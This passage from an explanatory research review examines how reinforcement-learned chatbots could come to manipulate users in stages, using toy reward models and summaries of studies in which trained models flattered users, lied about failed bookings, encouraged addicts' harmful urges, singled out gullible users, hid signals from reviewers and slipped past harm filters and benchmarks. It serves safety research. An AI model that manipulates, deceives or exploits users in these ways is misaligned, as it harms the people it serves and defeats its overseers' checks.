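| User's state | Reply | Reward | User's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Help | 1 | Guarded |
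| Guarded | Bond | 0.6 | Trusting |
| Guarded | Exploit | −1 | Guarded |
| Trusting | Help | 1 | Trusting |
| Trusting | Exploit | 2 | Trusting |

The user starts out guarded. Helping twice earns $1 + \gamma$, while bonding and then exploiting earns $0.6 + 2\gamma$. The second strategy wins if

$$0.6 + 2\gamma > 1 + \gamma, \quad \text{that is, if } \gamma > 0.4.$$

Bonding and then helping earns $0.6 + \gamma$, always less than helping twice, so the only reason to bond in this example is to exploit the user afterwards.

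The result depends on the numbers, which a developer normally doesn't know. If the reward for exploiting a trusting user were less than 1, bonding would not increase the chatbot's total reward. If helping also made users trusting, then for any γ above 0 the best strategy would be to help first and then exploit, and the first turn would be entirely honest.

The longer an agent must prepare before exploiting a user, the more reward the exploitation must earn. Suppose the agent needs five bonding turns before one act of exploitation, and each bonding turn earns 0.4 less than helping. With γ at 1, exploitation has to earn at least 2 points more than helping would at that turn. With γ at 0.9 it has to earn 2.8 more, and with γ at 0.5 almost 25 more. A scheme that takes weeks is therefore worth learning only if training barely discounts future reward or the final reward is very large.

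### Whether training would find the strategy

A high-reward strategy also has to occur before training can strengthen it. If the reward requires five preparatory turns in a row and the agent produces each one 5% of the time, all five occur about once in 3.2 million conversations ($0.05^5$). If it produces each one half the time, all five occur once in 32 conversations.

A language model probably starts nearer the second figure than an agent that begins with random behaviour, because it was trained on novels about seducers and news stories about romance scams. Once it has begun to write like a seducer, it will also tend to continue in that voice, because it learned to produce consistent text. If it makes the opening move 5% of the time but follows each move with the next one 90% of the time, the whole sequence appears about once in 30 conversations.

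*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) analyses this dependence mathematically and finds that what a base model can already do limits how efficiently training can discover good responses. The same limit should apply to bad responses. But developers also train models to be honest and considerate, which may reduce the probability of the opening move to far below 5%.

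An accident in a Google DeepMind experiment shows how strong such habits can be. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and penalized it for mentioning the applicant's nationality. In one run they reversed the sign by mistake and rewarded such mentions. The model still left nationality out. They think this was probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

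Even when the full sequence occurs, a single reward at the end doesn't show which turns produced it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that this problem, called credit assignment, gets harder as interactions get longer, and that many methods now derive a signal for each step from the final outcome. *VETTA* (2026), for example, trains a critic, a model that predicts future reward, to estimate the value of both whole replies and the tokens within them.

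A critic could make a staged scheme much easier to learn. Some users trust a chatbot from their first message. If the agent happens to exploit a few of them, the critic learns that a trusting user is worth 2 points on the next turn and a guarded one only 1. It can then credit a bonding reply as soon as the user warms to it. With five steps, the agent could learn the last one first and work backwards. If each step has a 5% chance of appearing, each new step would take about 20 attempts to appear, while the whole sequence would take about 3.2 million to appear by chance.

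Researchers develop these methods mainly for tasks such as coding and web search, where it is fine for an early step to serve a later one, but the methods are spreading to conversation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, includes a method for tutoring and recommendation that infers each turn's contribution with a fraction of the usual computation. The survey also describes systems in which a language model judges each turn. Such a judge could withhold credit from a manipulative turn only if it classified the turn as manipulative, and preparatory turns tend to look harmless.

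Training may also produce a simpler strategy than gradual influence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on whole conversations with simulated users and rewarded for the average score of its replies. The scores kept rising, while results on a separate evaluation first improved and then fell. The chatbot had partly learned the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once. A trick that raises the score of every reply needs no preparation, so the chatbot is likely to learn it long before a five-step scheme.

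### Drift without planning

An agent that pursues only the next reward can still move a person a long way. Suppose a user's opinion lies on a numerical scale, and the user most approves of replies 3 points beyond their current view. After each reply, the user adopts the position it expressed. With a discount factor γ of 0, the best reply is always 3 points further along, so after 20 turns the user has moved 60 points. A reply 60 points from their starting view would have appalled the user on the first turn. As in any incremental manipulation, the earlier replies made the later ones succeed, but the agent never gave up any reward.

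The example assumes that nothing pulls the user back. If friends and news reports undo a tenth of the user's total movement after every turn, the user has moved only about 24 points after 20 turns and never gets beyond 27. Isolation therefore matters even if the agent did not cause it. As Nora drifted away from her sister and Tom, she would lose the people most likely to pull her back.

Approval doesn't even have to favour exaggeration. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who starts out undecided between two claims, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot sees two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports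 whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, whichever claim it supports, and invents evidence if necessary.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with the impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate rose significantly. The user mistakenly treats selected evidence as a fair sample. If she leans slightly toward one side early on, the chatbot selects evidence for that side, so she leans further and is more likely to voice the same opinion again.

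Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true statements. False certainty became less common but still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could choose which truths to report. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic also became falsely certain less often, though some still did. They were most at risk when the chatbot was moderately sycophantic, since a chatbot that always agrees is easy to recognize as sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical result, that examples chosen to fit a person's belief raise their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

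These simulations show that drift can happen even when the agent has no plan and the user is rational. They can't show how often it happens, because real people also ask friends, get bored or change the subject. But the kind of reward that causes it is common. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, says that raters who compare replies within a single session tend to favour agreement and validation. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

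### Planning, drift and imitation

An agent can develop staged behaviour by planning, by greedy drift, or by imitating text. Carroll and colleagues consider imitation the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model.

| Route | Why the behaviour has stages | Early turns sacrifice reward? | Effect of training with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Early turns raise later rewards | Often | Removes the incentive |
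| Greedy drift | Each reply moves the person, and the next starts from there | No | None |
| Imitation | The model copies a sequence it has read | Makes no difference | None, unless single replies lose reward |

Planned, greedy and imitated influence can produce identical transcripts. If the chatbot asks Nora whether it is tiring to explain herself to Tom, the question could be planned to make her next renewal more likely, greedily chosen as the most agreeable thing to write at that moment, or imitated from stories in which a new friend replaces the old ones. An experimenter could tell these apart by changing the training. A planned question should become rarer if renewals no longer count toward the reward, and a greedy one should become rarer if raters stop rewarding validation. An imitated question should already appear before any reinforcement learning.

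The routes can also combine. Imitation makes planning easier to learn because it supplies complete sequences for training to strengthen. Training on single steps may also still produce behaviour that shows foresight. Farquhar and colleagues point out in *MONA* that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

### Incentives to change people

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that improve their results by changing their own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like or by making them more predictable. They call an incentive revealed if the learner would pick up the rewarded behaviour given unlimited training, and hidden otherwise.

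Setting the discount factor γ to 0 should hide any incentive to act for a later reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating loses half a point immediately and gains a full point on the next turn. Simple learners with γ at 0 almost never learned to cooperate, as intended. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Many now cooperated, although each still had γ at 0. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving their delayed points when the researchers compared scores, so they were the ones copied.

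Another algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs without copying. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current action with a benefit that the previous one had produced.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could push recommender systems towards long-term manipulation even if each round of training optimizes a short-term measure. For example, a company might train its chatbot on single replies but keep whichever version brings in the most renewals, so it would be selecting for the chatbot's effect on users over a month. Setting γ to 0 doesn't remove this pressure, though I expect it to be fairly weak, because a company compares only a handful of versions while training adjusts billions of parameters.

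If an agent changes what people want, it also becomes unclear whose wishes the reward should reflect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if he came to believe them. His reaction to the first one a system shows him is worth −100, but it makes him a believer, so each later reaction is worth 100. If the system maximizes Bob's reactions as they occur, the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him.

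They also prove a more general result for a simple setting in which a person can be in one of two states and cannot leave the second. If the average long-run reward is higher in the second state by any fixed margin, moving the person there is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon, because any temporary loss of reward from doing so eventually becomes negligible.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would also stop people from changing their minds for good reasons, so it isn't a general solution. Judging by his final preferences gives the system even more freedom to shape them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction, which leaves only inaction in Bob's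 case.

A longer horizon can discourage influence that people come to resent, though it encourages influence they never notice. Clickbait gains a website clicks now but loses its readers' trust later, so only a short-sighted recommender should choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The two-turn example shows both effects if we extend it into an endless conversation. If exploited users leave for good, bonding and then exploiting earns $0.6 + 2\gamma$ in total, while helping forever earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is larger for every γ. If exploited users notice nothing and stay, the agent can exploit them on every later turn, which earns more than helping once γ exceeds about 0.29.

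### Remedies and what they leave open

With γ at 0, the chatbot in the example has no incentive to bond with a guarded user, because helping earns 1 and bonding only 0.6. But it still has an incentive to exploit a user who already trusts it, because that earns 2 immediately. Greedy drift continues as before. With a short horizon, developers also lose the long-term benefits they wanted from a longer one, such as those of a tutor's question that frustrates a pupil today but helps next week.

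MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, tries to keep those benefits. The agent still optimizes one step at a time, but its reward for a step has two parts:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

One signal is the immediate reward, and the other is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The tutor's question can earn approval because a teacher understands why it should help. A chatbot's question about Tom would earn approval only if the overseer thought it would be good for Nora, regardless of its effect on renewals.

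Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Bonding with a user and then exploiting them fits this definition. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward when the program passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, it wrote better tests and better programs, although its measured reward was lower.

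In the loan experiment, the model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. Nationality predicted the right answer, but the model was not supposed to use it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, so the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this. However, the language-model experiments had only two steps and did not involve influencing a person.

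The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the decision-maker used each summary, the hidden signals returned. A chatbot company that estimated future usefulness from renewal data would make the same mistake. MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy either, because a flattering reply earns its reward in one step. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because it rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand and they considered the risks of those systems limited.

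*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) keeps the long horizon but removes one route to the reward. It calls part of the world delicate, such as a person's political beliefs, if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. When training scores an action, it calculates later rewards as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. If trust is delicate in the two-turn example, training scores exploitation as if the user were still guarded, so the scheme earns $0.6 - \gamma$ and always earns less than helping.

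The agent then has no incentive to change the person, but may still change them as a side effect. In a simulated news service, the method slowed the drift in readers' interests but did not stop it, because readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is harmless, a condition the researchers call stability and consider hard to prove. It also requires an estimate of how the person would have developed otherwise, and experiments alone cannot provide that estimate beyond a single step.

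Preventing greedy drift requires a limit on the change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one cap on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in a single step and another on the total shift, both measured against a baseline policy. The second cap is needed because a limit of 3 points per step would still allow the user who moves 3 points per turn to move all 60. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests tracking users over time and feeding signs of harm, such as declining skills, back into training. The mental-health chatbot Ash already learns from predictions of whether users will return days later, so the paper's claim that current methods consider only immediate preferences no longer holds for every product.

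Penalizing long-term harm makes the agent's reward depend on what happens to people later, which again gives it an incentive to influence the measurement. If a loneliness questionnaire measures the harm, for example, the agent could improve its score by persuading users that they aren't lonely. A strict cap avoids this problem, but it would treat a pupil who gives up a false belief after 20 good explanations much like the user who moved 60 points.

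## What agents learn when the person is simulated by a model

Researchers studying whether training leads to gradual influence mostly train agents on simulated users, because repeatedly releasing a manipulative chatbot to real people would be expensive and probably unethical. Several of these agents have learned to deceive or manipulate, but most of the experiments found no gradual behaviour. Where it does appear, it matters whether the agent discovered it through the reward or researchers seeded it with prompts or examples.

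### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both sets before the next round. Most runs used 160 conversations per environment in each round, which left ten good and ten bad examples.

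The researchers built four environments in which they expected approval to reward bad behaviour.

| Environment | Replies per conversation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the urge |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |
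| Booking assistance | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Lie about it, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | 2 | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every setting, with some exceptions in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one example from therapy talk, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wants approval for taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and advises her on how to hide it from her colleagues. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

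The speed of this change is surprising because the chatbot could find better-rated replies only by random sampling, and its safety training had made harmful ones rare. Williams and colleagues suggest that the training method is good at picking up small differences between acceptable replies. One reply to a gambler may be slightly more indulgent than the others and earn a slightly higher rating. Once such replies become normal, the next round of training starts from them. Training can therefore reach a very harmful reply through a series of milder ones, each earning slightly more than the last. A staged scheme may have no such series. In the earlier example with five bonding turns, a chatbot that stops after three loses reward and gains none.

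The chatbot discovered these harmful replies through the reward, although the researchers had chosen situations in which such replies would be rewarded. But in therapy talk and political questions, each conversation ended after one reply, so the chatbot could not influence the user gradually within a conversation.

Action advice comes closest to incremental manipulation. In this environment, the user is unsure whether to try something, such as online bingo. After the chatbot's first reply, a language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the simulation chose the outcome at random using that probability. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to exploit this by using its first reply to influence what the user did before the second. The first reply was therefore a preparatory turn of the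 simplest kind, but it was the only one, and the researchers had built in the link between the harmful action and later approval, a link they call unrealistic.

The prompts in booking assistance may also have made it easier for training to find one of the tactics, talking users out of their plans. After the booking failed, the error message included an instruction not to suggest the booking again. A chatbot that asks whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather is following that instruction.

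### Finding the users who can be exploited

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of users. Some were gameable, meaning that harmful replies could get positive feedback from them, while the others rewarded good advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while still advising everyone else properly.

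This can happen even if the simulated feedback is unrealistic for the average user, as long as a small minority responds in roughly the simulated way. The notes practically identified the users the chatbot could exploit, which might explain much of the targeting. The researchers tested this with populations in which half of the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers think the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful at first.

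In other versions, they removed the notes. When the users' opening messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled to tell the users apart in one-reply conversations but had no trouble with two replies. When the opening messages were identical, so that only later messages could reveal the difference, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

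Confidence tricksters also select victims by watching how people respond to a small first step. The chatbot could have selected users just by reading their second message, so the result does not show that it had learned to write its own first message as a test.

Longer conversations could make targeting easier, as a small calculation suggests. Suppose a chatbot gains one point for encouraging a harmful urge in a gameable user and loses one point for doing so with anyone else. It should then encourage the urge only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, even slight evidence is enough, which may be why the chatbot misjudged a fifth of the users who were not gameable. If only 2% are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs evidence that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A note about the user's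 gullibility may be enough by itself. Without notes, the chatbot has to gather the evidence from the user's messages, and two messages may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues also asked a chatbot trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before it replied. In one case, a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier was considering using it again to get through work. The chatbot wrote that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then encouraged him to take the drug.

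The reward can't have produced this apparent plan to retain a customer, because conversations in therapy talk ended after one reply and the chatbot had never received any reward from a returning user. The idea may have come from the original model's training text. The chatbot may also have been making an excuse for a reply that training had already made likely, since the prompt included repeated instructions to explain its motives. In most cases, the chatbot justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's own well-being, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. Written reasoning that mentions a long-term aim is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to pursue one.

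### Filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This helped little in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. They tried having it judge harm with a simple question, a written set of principles and a five-point scale. A fourth version used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking. This happened even though the filter could see the error that the user could not, and its instructions gave hiding an error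 as an example of deception.

The filter missed many of the manipulative conversations in booking assistance and action advice, so they stayed in the training data. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that were left.

Both failures would be worse for incremental manipulation. A filter that doesn't flag a suggestive remark about the weather is unlikely to flag a kind question about Tom. Showing the filter the whole conversation should help, but the one in booking assistance had that and still didn't detect what the chatbot was doing.

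Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether it praises an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user likes it. The toxicity test has the model complete 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each, and counts toxic completions. Even chatbots trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data during training improved some chatbots' scores, but they still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

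The bad behaviour also appeared outside the situations in which the chatbot had practised it. For example, a chatbot trained on action advice also lied about bookings. But tests made up of quiz questions and unfinished sentences don't include a vulnerable user who wants permission for something. Williams and colleagues recommend tests tailored to this kind of behaviour, which would have to include the users a chatbot might have learned to target.

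### Competing for simulated audiences

In therapy talk, the simulated users came close to asking for harmful replies. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a more ordinary incentive, competition between models to sell products, win votes or attract readers. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated people with different personalities then chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice, and in a variant called text feedback they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The model's prompt told it to remain truthful.

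The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The results below are for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
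| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements rose too, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%. Some individual changes were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description had not mentioned the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

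The trade-off between winning approval and staying honest is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and both rises in misrepresentation are relative increases from a baseline of 2.3%. The summary's election figures also combine results from different models. Llama won more readers in the social media task while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen misrepresented products more often but barely sold more. Competition for approval can therefore make a model less honest, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

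El and Zou also showed people sales pitches from the trained and the original Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the win rate in the simulation.

El and Zou's results support the claim that an audience's approval can reward dishonesty nobody asked for. They don't show gradual influence, because the audience saw only one message before choosing. A chatbot competing for Nora's subscription would have many more messages in which to win it.

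### Training on longer conversations

Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the chatbots did not behave significantly more harmfully than those trained on one or two steps. The researchers blame their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. That is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't confirm it. Because training was unstable, the result also isn't evidence that long conversations are safe.

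How the method assigned credit probably contributed to the difficulty. It scored whole conversations and used every reply in a high-scoring conversation as a good example. In a ten-reply conversation, a reply that annoyed the user still counts as good if the other nine went well. A clever preparatory reply gets no more credit than the small talk around it.

Researchers who train chatbots for emotional support have since worked on this problem. *MICA* (2026) explains that the obvious way to judge a reply, comparing it with other replies at the same point in the same conversation, is hard to apply over several turns because the simulated user responds differently to each reply and the conversations no longer share a point of comparison. It introduces a training method meant to give each turn its own credit and remain stable despite this difficulty. *EmoLLM* (2026) has the model reason about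 how its reply may change the user's needs and feelings. In practice, the model looks only a short way ahead, because predictions from a simulated user become less reliable the further they go.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents on complete conversations with a simulator trained to imitate users. The private thoughts and reactions the simulator generates also serve as feedback on individual replies. Agents trained with better simulators might transfer better to real people, and *UserRL* (2025) reports that some of its agents did even better with real users than with simulated ones. These projects aim to make assistants more helpful, and show that researchers can now train agents on conversations long enough for preparatory turns to matter.

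*EIBench* (2026) simulates a user with an emotional state and a state for the relationship with the chatbot, both of which change after every reply. Training rewards the chatbot for improving both states. This is sensible for emotional support, where people open up to someone they trust. But it also rewards the chatbot immediately for building trust, which would otherwise lead to reward only later.

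In the earlier two-turn example, a chatbot with γ at 0 helped a guarded user rather than bonding with them, because helping earned 1 and bonding earned 0.6. If the reward also included half a point whenever the relationship improved, bonding would earn 1.1 and become the best first reply even with γ at 0. On the next turn, exploiting the now trusting user would earn 2, while helping would earn only 1. The chatbot would therefore bond with the user and then exploit them without planning ahead, unless the damage to the relationship reduced the reward for exploitation by more than a point. Nobody has shown that *EIBench* produces such behaviour. Its reward contains nothing comparable to a subscription renewal, but the risk would arise if a company added one.

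Longer training can also make an agent more honest. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a seller to persuade a simulated buyer to come to a house showing. They measured deception as how much further the buyer's beliefs about the house were from the truth after the conversation than before it. This measure can register several slightly misleading remarks even if none is false. It also correlated better with human judgements of deception than a count of false statements did (0.79 versus 0.61).

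When the researchers rewarded the seller only for success, its deception score hardly changed, from 0.42 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its success score fell from 0.52 to 0.40 during the same training, so the seller had not learned to do what was rewarded. We can't tell from this whether the reward favoured deception, or how honest a more successful seller would have been.

Penalizing false beliefs had a much clearer effect. It reduced the deception score to 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than that of the ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model. The average success score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The method requires a list of facts to check the buyer's beliefs against, such as whether a house has a garage. No such list could show whether Nora should ring her sister, and her chatbot could have passed the check at every turn because it told her nothing false.

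### Training models to persuade other models

Other researchers train agents explicitly to change the listener's mind. These experiments can show whether agents learn gradual strategies when they are rewarded directly for influence. The agents don't necessarily learn to manipulate, because good arguments also change minds.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its experiments on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics about influencing a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a shopper thinks a gadget has a 30% chance of being good, and buys it if the chance is at least 50%. A reviewer who profits from sales announces that they will recommend every good gadget and three out of seven bad ones. The reviewer then recommends 60% of all gadgets, and half of these are good, so the shopper buys all of them. If the reviewer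 recommended only the good ones, the shopper would buy 30%. The reviewer's rule therefore doubles sales, even though the shopper knows the rule and draws the right conclusion from each recommendation.

Cheng and You turned this into a debate between two language models. A sender argues for a claim, and a receiver rates its opinion from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support). The sender's reward is how far the receiver's rating rises from its initial value. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the sender and used an 8-billion-parameter one as the receiver.

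Three rounds of messages moved the receiver by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 points after. The sender also became more persuasive with two receivers absent from its training, so it had learned more than how to persuade one particular receiver. Its average gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with a Mistral model, and from 0.80 to 0.87 with a Qwen model. Training mattered less than the choice of model, since the much larger DeepSeek-R1 moved the original receiver by 1.27 points without any of this training.

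In Cheng and You's training set-up, each episode ends after the sender writes one message and the receiver responds, so the sender could not earn reward by using one message to prepare for the next. The three-round results probably reflect better individual messages whose effects add up. According to the paper, the models relied mainly on evidence, credibility and the impact of a decision, which are often part of rational persuasion.

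In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) found it too difficult to train agents to persuade over whole conversations, so they rewarded each message for the change in agreement that followed it (γ = 0 in the terms used earlier). One agent trained this way increased the listener's agreement for three turns, after which agreement levelled off and even declined. Another agent, ToMAP, also listed likely objections before it argued and used a small predictor to estimate how firmly the listener held each one.

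ToMAP kept gaining agreement over ten turns and ended up moving the listener 10.6 percentage points further than the agent without these aids. It more often looked for common ground, made concessions and answered objections before the listener raised them, and it relied less on emotional appeals. Han and colleagues had not programmed any of these techniques into it.

Here a trained agent followed the greedy route described in the previous section. The listener's opinion moved steadily over a long conversation, although training never rewarded a message for its effect on a later one. The experiment shows that an agent trained with a one-turn horizon can still influence a listener gradually, especially if it can estimate what the listener currently believes. It doesn't show manipulation, because ToMAP was trained to persuade and mostly used arguments.

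In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader on whole conversations, rewarding it for estimated changes in the listener's beliefs at each turn. Their simulated listeners have hidden reasons to resist, such as a firm belief, a threatened self-image, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings. Rules in the listener's prompt make it more resistant when the persuader is pushy. If the persuader uses the same strategy more than twice without progress, the listener becomes immune to that strategy.

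After each exchange, the system puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener outside the conversation, for example whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. It doesn't wait for a full answer but reads off the probabilities that the listener's model assigns to "yes" and "no". The belief score $B_t$ is the average difference between these probabilities, so it runs from −1 to 1. The reward for turn $t$ is

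$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}.$$

Over a conversation of $T$ turns, the intermediate scores cancel and the rewards add up to $(B_T - B_0)/2$. Training credits each message with both the change it produces and the changes that follow. An agent could therefore learn to send a message that makes the listener less open at first if it makes later messages work better, which was impossible in the training of ToMAP.

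The persuader also receives 3 points if the listener fully accepts the proposal, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for indecision and −3 for rejection. A separate language model adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on the quality of the persuader's strategy. Training conversations last up to six turns.

The trained persuader, a model with 4 billion parameters, obtained full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The rate fell to 35.8% when the same model was trained without the belief rewards, and to 19.2% when it was trained with only those rewards, although another 37.5% of listeners then accepted conditionally. Training with only the belief rewards taught the agent to make listeners receptive but gave it little reward for pressing for a decision. Giving the belief rewards too much weight had a similar effect. In terms of the human schemes, rewarding only trust or openness taught the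 agent to prepare listeners, and rewarding the outcome taught it to extract something from them.

The persuader also worked on listeners played by models not used in its training. On a subset of 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from 52% of listeners played by the model used in training, 75% of those played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

The agent's conversations followed a clear order, although Liu and colleagues had not instructed it to use one. About 80% of its first messages contained an open question about the listener's concerns. These questions then became rarer, while detailed plans and requests for a commitment became more common and peaked in the middle of the conversation. This is the best evidence among these experiments that training can teach an agent to behave in stages.

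The result is weaker evidence that the agent discovered preparatory turns because of their later benefits. The researchers did not directly seed the pattern of asking questions first, but much of the set-up favoured it. The untrained model already asked more questions at the beginning than later, so training had a pattern to build on. One of the three questions put to the listener is whether the persuader has understood its worries, so asking about those worries could earn reward immediately. The simulator's rules also punish pressure, and the model that judged strategy may prefer a persuader who listens first.

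A good doctor also asks about a patient's worries before recommending a treatment, so the order isn't manipulative in itself. It would become manipulative if the persuader used the answers to weaken the listener's judgement. The belief rewards can't distinguish these cases, because none of the three questions is about whether the listener feels pressured. Liu and colleagues point out that adding such a question to the rewards could penalize manipulative pressure directly.

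Preparation also appears in learned attacks against safety-trained models. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *MJ* that some turns make immediate progress while others mainly prepare for later ones.

A cleaner test for preparatory turns would reward a persuader only for the listener's final decision and check whether it still learned to ask questions first. The listener would have to be as likely to accept a direct request on the first turn as on any later turn, unless the persuader had learned something useful in between. If the persuader then began to ask questions that it had rarely asked before training, the most likely explanation would be that those questions helped it persuade the listener later.

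## What changes when the target is a real person

Researchers have directly tested whether strategies learned in simulation work on people. They trained agents on a model of people, then had them play simple games against real participants, who had only a few cents at stake.

### Exploiting people's choices without conversation
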